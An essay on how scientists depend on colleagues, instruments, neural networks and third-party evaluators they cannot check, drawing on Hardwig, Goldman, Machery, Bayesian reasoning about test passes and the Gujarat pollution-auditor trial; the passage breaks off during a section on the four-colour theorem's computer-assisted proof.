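# How scientists rely on evaluators of tools they cannot inspect

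## How scientists depend on each other's word, in a particle-physics experiment

Scientists work with instruments, computer programs and machine-learning models (programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote). They mostly cannot check these tools themselves. An astronomer who downloads an image from a space telescope did not build the detector, and a biologist who uses a computer's prediction of a protein's shape usually could not explain how the program produced it. Scientists rely instead on the maker's documentation, a colleague's experience, or the findings of an evaluator, a person or body that tests a tool and reports the result to people who did not test it.

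Philosophers call this situation epistemic dependence, which means that one person needs another's work or word in order to know something. Their early cases were about scientists who depended on other scientists, with little about tools. Most of the vocabulary in later arguments about software and AI comes from those cases.

### Ninety-nine authors

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the American philosopher John Hardwig (1985) gave a much-cited example. He reproduced the first page of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors from universities and laboratories in the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan. At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, they had fired high-energy photons into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles for cameras to photograph. They were looking for particles that contain a charm quark, which are heavy and decay almost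 at once. Hardwig mistakenly presents the paper as a measurement of how long these particles live, though the error does not affect his argument. The page he reproduced concerns how readily photons produce them, and the team had published lifetimes earlier, from part of the same data.

He learned about the work from William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee and one of the 99. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided up the analysis. They looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that showed charm. The West Coast group alone, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent some 60 person-years analyzing about a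 third of the data. The total is at least 160 person-years, not counting analysis of the rest of the data.

No author could vouch for all of the work, partly because it would have taken one person too long to repeat. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, so a physicist working alone would have been using an obsolete one long before finishing. Even with enough time, nobody would have had all the necessary skills. All 99 authors were experimentalists, and none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed, built and maintained the apparatus.

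The analysis also depended on judgements about which events to count. The team threw out any decay with fewer than two charged products, and any two-pronged decay that a converting photon or a strange particle could explain. The published figure is based on the 37 of 47 events that remained after all such cuts. To dispute a cut, a reader would need to know a good deal about the chamber, the cameras and how one kind of track can be mistaken for another. According to Hardwig, many of the authors would not even have known how a given number in the article was produced. A few people who had worked most closely with the data wrote a draft, and the whole team then met to argue over the methods of analysis and the presentation. The team therefore checked the work, apparently seriously, but each person who did so was taking most of the experiment on the word of others.

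The case was extreme in 1985, though less so for particle physics. Hardwig counted 42 articles on elementary particles and fields in three months of the journal *Physical Review Letters* in 1983, and only five had a single author.

### Who knows the result?

Hardwig based an argument about knowledge on this case. Philosophers have traditionally held that a person knows something only if it is true and the person believes it and has good reasons for it. They usually took "good reasons" to mean evidence that the person possesses. Hardwig asked how this account applies when the evidence is divided among many people.

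His own version uses letters; the names and jobs here are added for illustration. Anna has tested the high-resolution camera and knows how much detail it can resolve. Carl examines the film and, relying on Anna's word about the camera, concludes that certain kinks in the tracks are real decays. Ben has measured the photon beam. Dora uses Ben's beam figures and Carl's count of decays to calculate how often photons produce charm. Emil, at another university, reads Dora's result and uses it. Suppose the result is true and there is no other way to reach it. Who knows it? Anna and Ben have never seen it, Dora calculated it without having their evidence, and Emil has only Dora's word.

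There are three possible answers. The first is that nobody knows the result, since nobody has all the evidence. Hardwig set this answer aside, suggesting that it would take courage to hold that cooperative science does not produce knowledge. The second is that Dora and Emil know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The third is that the group knows it, so Dora may say "we know" but not "I know". In 1985 Hardwig did not choose between the last two and invited his readers to pick whichever they found easier to accept. De Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, defends the third answer, arguing that where scientists depend on each other strongly enough, only a collective can meet the demand for justification. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, focuses on the individual and proposes a way that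 believing on trust can amount to knowledge.

The choice matters less than it may seem, because both answers require trust. Even if it is the group that knows, Dora needs reason to think that Anna and Ben did their part before she can speak for the group. Hardwig discussed such reasons in a second paper, published in 1991. According to Rolin (2020), in *Trust in Science*, he defended a principle of testimony there: if a hearer has good reasons to believe that a speaker has good reasons to believe something, then the hearer has good reasons to believe it too. Testimony has a wider sense here than in a courtroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts from any act of saying, telling or asserting. Such a statement serves as testimony when someone accepts it because a particular person or organization made it, without checking it.

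According to Hardwig, a hearer has good reasons of this kind when the speaker has four qualities. The speaker must be honest, both about believing the claim and about having good reasons for it, and must know what counts as a good reason in the field. The speaker must also be conscientious and able to judge the limits of his or her own knowledge. Philosophers often shorten this list to competence and honesty. The last two qualities matter because a truthful, well-trained scientist can still pass on a wrong number through haste, or through confidence in a technique that she has not mastered.

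Hardwig held that a hearer's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the speaker knows what she is talking about. He argued that the case for the result is no stronger after Emil hears that Dora has evidence than it was before. This is open to challenge, because if competent and honest physicists seldom report false results, their reporting this one makes it more likely to be true, which is what evidence ordinarily means. Hardwig anticipated the objection and fell back on a weaker claim, that the hearer's reasons depend logically on the speaker's. The argument needs only this weaker claim. If Anna's camera test was faulty, then Carl, Dora and Emil are all wrong together, and a thousand more readers who accept the paper add nothing to the support for it.

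Hardwig also considered how an outsider might check on an expert, and saw only limited ways to do it. She can ask other experts who does the best work, but then she relies on their word too. She can raise objections, but the experts will have to decide whether the objections are any good. She can fairly ask whether the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, refuses to admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought such questions matter less between equals, who can test the argument itself and will notice if a colleague is biased. An outsider cannot test the argument, so she may have little else to rely on.

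### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in 1986, and most later writers follow her. To rely on a thing or a person is to act on the assumption that they will perform. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had made no commitment to them. Trust also assumes goodwill in someone who can be held responsible, and a person whose trust fails is entitled to feel betrayed.

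Scientists' reactions to fraud fit this description. Physicists are annoyed when a magnet breaks down, but a colleague who invents data has wronged them. Hardwig observed that a scientific community is horrified when a fraud comes to light, and he attributed this to each researcher having to face how much of his own work rests on work he could not verify.

Does science need trust in Baier's sense, or is reliance enough? (The philosopher Edouard Machery denies that science needs trust, but he uses the word in his own sense.) In 1991 Hardwig considered and rejected a proposal to rely on incentives instead of character. On this proposal, if fraud ends careers, a hearer need only assume that the speaker looks after his own interests. Hardwig replied that there are no "people-proof" institutions. Rolin reports a more detailed reply from Karen Frost-Arnold, who points out that the proposal works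 only if somebody always detects bad conduct and punishes it effectively. Peer reviewers assess whether a paper is original, significant and well argued, but they do not audit every stage of the research. Universities and journal editors can often impose discipline only locally.

These replies show that incentives alone do not fully justify trust, but not that judgements of character make up the difference. Such judgements fail too, since a successful fraudster is by definition someone whose colleagues thought well of him. Torsten Wilholt makes an argument, which Rolin also sets out, that does not depend on anyone cheating. Whoever accepts a hypothesis on incomplete evidence has decided how much risk of error is tolerable, and that decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Anyone who relies on the result also accepts that decision. A scientist can be competent and afraid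 of punishment and still not have weighed the consequences as the user would have wished. Rolin concludes that evidence about character and evidence about institutions supplement each other, which seems about right.

It is less clear how to understand trust in organisations. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, argues that trusting a research result inevitably means trusting collective bodies, at least in part. Other philosophers, including Katherine Hawley, think "reliance" is the better word for our dealings with groups. The question has some practical importance because many evaluators are committees, companies or institutes.

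### Two research groups at work

Hardwig had one physicist's account of one experiment. Susann Wagenknecht, then a doctoral researcher at Aarhus University in Denmark, observed and interviewed scientists to learn how they handle their dependence on each other. Wagenknecht's *A Social Epistemology of Research Groups* (2016) compares a molecular biology laboratory, whose members shared a discipline, with a planetary science group that combined several.

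Wagenknecht found less trust among scientists than Hardwig's argument would lead one to expect, according to the summary in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"* (Rolin 2014). The scientists wanted some experience of working with a new colleague before they trusted that person's competence, so trust grew slowly. They questioned each other about how they had obtained a result, and sometimes watched a colleague at work. They compared what a colleague told them with what they already knew, or sought a second opinion. They also relied on institutions such as peer review and the replication of experiments. They rarely believed a result on trust alone. Usually a scientist understood part of the evidence and trusted a colleague for the rest. Some trust was still necessary, because the person who ran the experiment always knew details that the others did not.

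How far such checking can go depends on what the checker can understand. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or assess it in depth. It is translucent if she has that expertise but left the work to someone else. Wagenknecht adds that many real cases lie in a grey zone between the two. A molecular biologist who receives a photograph of a colleague's experiment can interpret it herself, but she still has to assume that the colleague carried out the experiment properly. A member of an interdisciplinary team may lack the expertise even to interpret a colleague's results.

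Rolin accepts these findings but argues that scientists treat competence and honesty differently. They look for evidence of competence, but they assume honesty until they have a reason to doubt it, partly because they think it wrong to suspect a colleague without cause. This matters because most of the strategies Wagenknecht describes catch mistakes rather than fraud. Someone who fabricates data carefully will produce figures that fit what everyone already believes, and will have answers ready for any questions.

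Wagenknecht's study shows that scientists can reduce their need for trust, and how. But it covers only two groups, whose members could talk to each other, so it doesn't show how much 99 authors on three continents could reduce theirs. It does cast doubt on the habit, in the philosophical literature, of treating trust between scientists like trust in personal relationships. In the chapter *Epistemic Trust*, Wagenknecht warns that what holds between children or friends need not hold between scientists who work together professionally. Baier's account of trust in terms of goodwill and betrayal may well fit friends better.

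### Three reasons why a user cannot look inside a tool

Users can't question a telescope the way Wagenknecht's scientists question each other, so to find out whether it works they must inspect it, test it or ask someone who has. Jebeile (2018), in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, studied what hinders inspection of Herschel, a space observatory that operated from 2009 to 2013. Its instruments turned light into electronic signals. Teams on the ground made images from these signals by running them through a series of programs, known as pipelines, that corrected errors and converted the data into physical units. Each team started from what the previous team had produced, so an early error could persist into the finished image.

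Often the user lacks the expertise to assess a tool. To assess a Herschel pipeline, an astronomer had to know the physics of the sources, the optics of the instrument, and enough mathematics and programming to follow the corrections, and few knew all of this. The obstacle is a lack of time and talent, which a user can in principle overcome by studying or by bringing in a colleague with the expertise.

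In other cases the user could understand the tool but someone withholds access to it. The Herschel space telescope carried a star tracker, a device that works out where the telescope is pointing from the positions of stars. Checks in orbit showed that the instruments' fields of view were not accurately aligned with the telescope. The manufacturer treated the tracker's specifications as industrial property and refused to disclose them, so the scientists measured the pointing errors over several campaigns and reduced them to below one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree). Testing from outside was enough for this one well-defined quantity, which they could compare with the known positions of stars.

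No amount of training or disclosure would remove the remaining obstacle. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote on computer simulation, called a process essentially opaque to a person if that person, given the kind of being he or she is, cannot know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. The same process might be clear to a being with a much larger memory and a quicker mind. Jebeile explains why many computations are essentially opaque to humans. They run too fast to follow, and slowing them down would not help much because, although each step is easy to understand alone, there are too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

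These obstacles are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. An astronomer can learn optics, and a contract or a law can oblige a manufacturer to open its files, but neither remedy lets a person follow a billion steps of arithmetic. Real tools often present all three obstacles, and a company that keeps its model secret may find it convenient to describe the model as inherently mysterious.

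Herschel's users came to accept images that none of them could fully check. According to Jebeile, they did so by sending queries and complaints to the people who processed the data, who revised the pipelines until the exchanges died down. This took two to four years, depending on the product. She regards the end of the exchanges as a sign that the processing had become robust, meaning that it did its job reliably and durably. But the exchanges could also end while errors remain, because users complain about images that look wrong and would not notice an error that produces a plausible image.

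### Trusting the makers

A thermometer cannot be honest or dishonest, so its reading is not testimony, and it cannot betray anyone. But on the usual account, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg has set out, someone who relies on a device is trusting the people who designed and built it, and who had reason to expect that others would depend on the result. If the thermometer reads two degrees high because the factory skipped the calibration, the user has a complaint against the factory.

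The account fits the charm experiment well. The physicists who took the data did not fully understand the apparatus, but they depended on people who understood it, individually or between them. Each of those people could have explained why their part could be expected to work. The account also fits Herschel's star tracker, though less comfortably, since the users depended on a manufacturer that presumably knew the specifications but would not share them.

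A trained neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, makes this harder to maintain. Suppose physicists want a network to pick out particle decays in bubble-chamber photographs. The network takes in the brightness of every point in a photograph as a list of numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and sends the sum to the next layer, or sends zero if the sum is negative. The final layer gives a single number, which the physicists read as the probability that the photograph shows a decay. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Nobody chooses their values, which start out random. The developers feed in photographs that people have already labelled, and a program measures the error in the network's answers, calculates which small change to each parameter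 would reduce it, and makes those changes, repeating the process many times. A layer of 1,000 units that each receive 1,000 numbers has a million weights, and large models have many billions.

The developers can print out every one of these numbers and they understand the arithmetic, but they cannot tell from the numbers why the network called one photograph a decay and another not. No single weight stands for "a kink in the track". Each feature the network responds to depends on a great many weights together, and each of those weights also affects its response to other features. The network may have learned to recognise kinks. Or, if most of the decays in the labelled photographs came from one camera with a scratched lens, it may have learned to recognise the scratch. The list of parameters would look much the same either way, and so would the score on further pictures from that camera.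 Researchers can trace parts of what a network computes, but the resulting explanations are far less complete than the one an engineer can give of a thermometer.

The makers of a network know how they built it, what data they used and how it performed in tests, but they don't know how it produced a given output in the way a thermometer's maker knows how it produced a reading. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) argues that this is a problem for anyone who thinks science needs trust between accountable people.

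## How to judge an evaluator whose work one cannot check

If a network's makers cannot explain its outputs, a scientist who wants to use it can still ask whether an evaluator has tested it. Usually she cannot check the evaluator's work either, because she did not see the test data and may not know enough statistics to tell a good test from a bad one. She has to judge the evaluator by other signs, and philosophers disagree about how much she must assume when she does.

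### Relying on people who may be wrong

In *Science Without Trust* (2025), Machery, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that scientists can work together without trusting each other. His argument depends heavily on his definitions, which differ from Baier's. He defines trusting a scientist's report as believing and acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for it. Relying on her means assuming only that she can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. She does not need goodwill, and may report carefully out of habit or to protect her career.

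Machery's main example is a baseball manager choosing a line-up. Even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. Ty Cobb averaged .366 over his career, or about 37 hits in every 100 official attempts. A manager would not bet at even odds that Cobb would get a hit next time, so he does not trust Cobb to hit, in Machery's sense of the word. But he still puts Cobb in the line-up, because Cobb can hit and tries to. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from someone who admits to being unsure, then ask again on meeting somebody else.

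According to Machery, relying on someone's word is justified when the reasons for doing so actually indicate competence and the right intention. A manager has such reasons if he picks his team using batting statistics rather than a horoscope. To justify relying on one person rather than another, the reasons must indicate greater competence or a firmer intention. These conditions are similar to Hardwig's requirements of competence and honesty but are weaker, since the person need not be right most of the time.

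Machery accepts the objection that scientists do trust their colleagues, but says he is asking whether they must. To show why this matters, he describes a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher had invented the data behind results she had been presenting. She had stopped reviewing his original data after his first exciting findings. If science needed trust, she would have to give up research or go on trusting people without justification. On Machery's view, she can continue as long as she chooses collaborators based on genuine signs of competence and intention, and questions what they tell her. He proposes replacing "Trust, but verify" with "Rely on, and verify."

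A critic might also say that what Machery calls reliance is just trust, properly understood. Machery does not want to argue over the word, but he points out that people told to trust science usually take this to mean that scientists are getting things right, which is a much stronger claim than that they are doing their best.

Machery's argument helps a scientist decide whom to ask, but it is less useful for deciding what to build on. A baseball team can score even if one hitter fails, whereas in the charm experiment one faulty camera test could spoil every later result. If a result depends on five contributions, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about a third. So a scientist who assumes only that each colleague might be right has little reason to believe the final result. She also needs some idea of how often each colleague is right,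 which a baseball manager gets from batting averages.

Machery's account also requires someone with intentions. A person can try to get a test right, and perhaps a committee can, but a neural network does not try to do anything. In Machery's sense of "rely", scientists can rely only on the people who made or tested the network.

### What a novice can find out

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, if she cannot settle the question herself and has no time to become an expert. Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because a novice who lacks the experts' reasons may still have her own reasons to think that one expert's are better. He imagined a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, who hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing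 car. The man can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A scientist should likewise stop believing an evaluator on learning that the evaluator never had access to the tool and worked only from the maker's description.

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

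A novice can seldom assess experts' arguments directly, because most of the premises belong to a field she does not know. But if she sees one expert answer every objection while another leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman put less weight on quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can also produce. Rolin reports a similar worry from the philosopher Ben Almassi, who notes that there is a market for certain kinds of rhetoric in business, law and politics. Rolin also reports warning signs from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that a novice can look for without following the argument. Experts who avoid peer review, refuse to share data or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it are not being accountable to their own field. These signs help her spot bad experts more than identify good ones, since plenty of people share their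 data and are still wrong.

A degree or professional licence means that experts at some institution were satisfied with a person's methods and knowledge. Rolin objects that the novice must then decide which institutions to believe. She describes an answer by Stephen Turner, who compares the evaluation of science to a market. People want certificates that reduce the risk of relying on a bad source. Universities, journals and funding agencies supply them, and those whose certificates prove reliable gain credibility. Turner adds that the market works well only if no one body has a monopoly and new ones can enter. It also matters who the customers are, because a reader wants an accurate certificate, while someone who buys one for his own product may prefer a favourable one.

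An evaluator's interests are often easier to find out about than their competence. Goldman cites a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they expected to do well, or kept unfavourable analyses unpublished. Either way, the reader should give less weight to a favourable conclusion when a company paid for it. Rolin reports Kevin Elliott's view that the source of funding matters most when findings are ambiguous or need a lot of interpretation. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to notice. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates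 its evidence to outsiders because it is competing with other fields for money.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can check some of an expert's past answers even if they could not have answered the questions themselves, because some statements that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to assess later. His example was a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only someone who knew astronomy could judge it, but on that day anyone there will be able to. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see that the car runs again after a repair. Luck is an unlikely explanation when an expert repeatedly picks the right answer from thousands of possible ones. Experts with proven records can then vouch for the people they have trained, which restores some of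 the value of credentials.

Rolin replies that outsiders often can't recognise success in a field, and that an expert's good record in one field can mislead people into trusting them in another. Goldman himself admitted that novices can only occasionally look up an expert's record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to investigate the witnesses.

Another weakness of an evaluator's record is that it tends to reveal only one kind of mistake. People will blame her if she passes a tool that then breaks down in use. But if she fails a good tool, perhaps nobody will ever use it and discover the mistake, so she could earn a good reputation by failing almost everything.

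Rolin worries that collecting all this evidence could become as demanding as studying the science itself, which would remove the point of depending on other people. She suggests that it is sometimes enough to presume trustworthiness, as scientists presume each other's honesty. This seems fair for a colleague with nothing to gain from a particular answer, but when a company reports tests of its own product, there is reason for doubt from the start.

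### What a pass is worth

Much of this evidence bears on how often an evaluator makes mistakes. Bayes's rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much those mistakes matter. Suppose that half of all tools of some kind are sound, meaning that they work as well as their users need. Before any test, then, the probability that a given tool is sound is 50%. An evaluator passes 90% of sound tools and 20% of unsound ones. The probability that a tool is sound, given that it has passed, is

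P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 tools, of which 100 are sound. It passes 90 of the sound tools and 20 of the unsound ones, so 90 of the 110 tools that pass are sound, or 82%. Only 10 of the 90 that fail are sound, or 11%.

A more lenient evaluator might also pass 90% of sound tools but pass 60% of unsound ones. Then 150 tools would pass, 90 of them sound, so a pass would raise the probability that a tool is sound only from 50% to 60%. Both evaluators could truthfully advertise that they "correctly approve 90% of sound tools", but that figure is nearly useless without the percentage of unsound tools they pass. The starting probability matters as well. If only one tool in ten were sound, a pass from the stricter evaluator would raise the probability to just 33%.

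Selective reporting can do as much damage as leniency. Suppose a developer has the stricter evaluator test each tool five times, with independent errors, and publishes only the best result. A sound tool will almost certainly pass at least once. An unsound tool fails all five tests with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes at least once about 67% of the time. Out of 200 tools, the developer can publish passes for practically all of the 100 sound ones and about 67 of the unsound ones. A tool with a published pass therefore has a 60% probability of being sound, the same as with the lenient evaluator, although each test was as good as before. A company that privately tests several variants of a language model and publishes only the best score gains a similar advantage.

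The unpublished results can matter more than the published one. If a reader knew that a tool had passed one test and failed four, she would put the probability that it is sound at about one in 900. So it helps to know how many tests there were and whether anyone decided beforehand which would count.

### Where to set the pass mark

The evaluator could make a pass more informative by raising the pass mark. Suppose she tests 100 sound tools and 100 unsound ones, and now passes 60% of the sound tools and 5% of the unsound ones. Of the 65 tools that pass, 60 are sound, or about 92%. But she now rejects 40 sound tools instead of 10.

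Whether the higher mark is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If using an unsound tool does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, as might be true of an alarm in a hospital, the higher mark causes 90 units of harm and the original mark 210, counting each rejected sound tool as one unit. If both mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for a program that suggests which experiment to try next, the higher mark causes 45 units and the original mark 30. The evaluator cannot learn which case she is in by testing more skilfully. She has to judge the consequences of each mistake, which is Wilholt's point about the risk of error applied to a test.

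A reader who sees only the word "pass" can't tell how the evaluator weighed the risk of passing a bad tool against the risk of failing a good one, and can't practically ask every evaluator about her values. Wilholt argues that research communities therefore need shared conventions about acceptable error. Many fields, for example, call a result statistically significant only if it would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. Nobody has shown that 5% is the correct figure. Like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, it is useful mainly because everybody follows it. Readers who know the convention know roughly what risk a researcher accepted, even if they know nothing about the researcher. An evaluator who adopts a looser standard without saying so therefore misleads them, even if she thinks the standard is sensible.

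Conventions take time to develop and may not suit every user. A new kind of tool may have none, in which case a statement that someone has "validated" it conveys very little. The reader needs the error rates, or at least the pass mark and the reasons for it.

### When evaluators agree

Asking a second evaluator can reduce doubts about the first, but it helps less the more their errors overlap. Suppose the second evaluator, like the first, passes 90% of sound tools and 20% of unsound ones, and that her errors are independent. Of the 90 sound tools that have already passed, she passes 81, and of the 20 unsound ones she passes four. So 81 of the 85 tools with two passes are sound, or 95%. But if she repeats the first evaluator's errors, perhaps because both used the same flawed test data, she passes the same 110 tools. The probability that a tool is sound then stays at 82%, however many more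 evaluators repeat those errors. Most real cases probably fall between these two. For example, if she passes 81 of the sound tools and ten of the unsound ones, 89% of the tools with two passes are sound.

Goldman worked out the general rule when he discussed whether a novice should side with the more numerous experts. Call the experts X and Y and the claim H. The strength of their joint support for H depends on how much likelier they are to agree on it if it is true than if it is false. This ratio is the product of two others:

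[P(X accepts H | H true) / P(X accepts H | H false)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H false)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no further evidence for H. This can happen even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. Goldman's examples were a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that people pass on without checking. Y's agreement counts only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, for example by doing a separate experiment or looking critically for flaws in X's reasons. Goldman concluded that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group that lacks these qualities.

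In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) argues against Goldman that agreement without independence is not worthless in general. He says Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and Goldman's examples are not convincing. He offers a qualified defence of relying on how many experts agree.

Some cases favour Coady. Suppose a novice knows nothing about X. Y never checks X's claims, but she chose to follow X after comparing the records of several experts. Y's agreement then gives the novice some evidence that X is reliable, and so indirectly some evidence for H, even though Y would have repeated any mistake X made. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because a novice who doesn't know how good X is should think Y's support more likely if X tends to be right. His guru example leaves out this kind of evidence because the guru's followers show no discernment.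 Y's support adds no further evidence once the novice knows exactly how reliable X is.

Coady also grants that Goldman's principle hints at an important truth, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. Once the first few agree, the next person can reasonably copy them even if her own evidence favors a different choice. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a long run of agreement may rest on the evidence of two or three people. Something like this could happen when laboratories adopt a program because other laboratories use it.

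*Belief Dependence*, a later paper by Barnett, proposes that if one could have been certain in advance that two people, or twenty, would reach the same conclusion, their shared opinion is worth only as much as the opinion of one of them. A scientist with two favourable reports on a tool can therefore ask whether the second evaluator would have noticed if the first report had been wrong, and whether she would have said so. She is more likely to have noticed if she used different data and methods, but whether she would have said so may depend on who was paying her.

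### A trial with pollution auditors

The calculations above treat an evaluator's error rates as fixed, but how she gets her work can change them. Four economists tested this with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat likely to cause heavy pollution had been required to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly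 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. The economists inferred that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by repeating them on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial the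 colleges back-checked readings at some of those plants too, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The figures were especially bad for airborne particles from boilers, where auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit and back-checks found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. About 41% of plants were within the limit, but auditors passed 93%. By Bayes's rule, even if auditors passed every plant that complied, no more than 44% of the plants they passed were within the limit. A regulator could therefore have ignored the audits and judged plants almost as well from the average compliance rate.

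The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were less likely to report compliance at the plants under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it seems to have come mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The effect on air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Several very dirty plants in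 the comparison group also account for part of the average difference.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution rose sharply when they began to pay auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but every auditor in the new system received it at the same time, so something else may have contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. A reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks if plants could still choose their auditors, and random assignment would not get the measurements done if the fee did not cover their cost.

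The trial fits poorly with Turner's comparison with a market. Gujarat's many auditors competed hard on price, but their customers were the plants, many of which wanted a favourable report. The trial also complicates the advice to judge evaluators by their character. The same firm behaved differently depending on who had hired it, so even a good judge of character could have misjudged it without knowing about the contract. In Machery's terms, whether these auditors were trying to report accurately depended a good deal on how they got their work.

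The economists warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries, but scientific tools raise the same conflict of interest whenever the maker chooses and pays the tester. A scientist can ask who picked the evaluator, whether the fee depended on the result, and whether anyone repeated a sample of the tests, and if so, who. The colleges that repeated tests in Gujarat had no business to lose by reporting high readings, because they belonged to a different class of auditor that would never audit these plants directly.

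Other features of the trial have no close equivalent in science. The regulator in Gujarat could have a plant's electricity cut off, and neither a journal nor a user of software has that power. The auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution but did not always do so or report the results honestly. Changing who paid them, and for what, could fix that, but it would not help an honest evaluator who hasn't realised that her test data are flawed.

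Back-checks also need something reliable to check against. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney or drain again a few days later. In science, a second measurement may be impossible, or the second team may have to use the same data as the first. If it uses the same data, its agreement with the first team is no better evidence than that of the evaluator who repeats her colleague's errors.

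## Computer-assisted proofs and the referees who could not check them

Mathematics should be an easy case for evaluators because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. If the proof is short enough to read, a referee with enough training and time can check it line by line without taking the author's word for anything. Some important proofs since 1976 have been too long to check this way.

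### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof that relied on more than a thousand hours of computer time.

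Appel and Haken began by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered one with as few regions as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Suppose this smallest counterexample had a region with just three neighbours. One could shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free, and the map did not need five after all. Mathematicians call such a region reducible, because no smallest counterexample can contain it. Kempe had also dealt with regions that have four neighbours, but his argument failed for five. Appel and Haken replaced the five-neighbour case with a list of nearly 1,500 larger clusters of regions. They argued that every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these clusters, and that all of them are reducible. So there is no smallest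 counterexample, and four colours are enough for every map.

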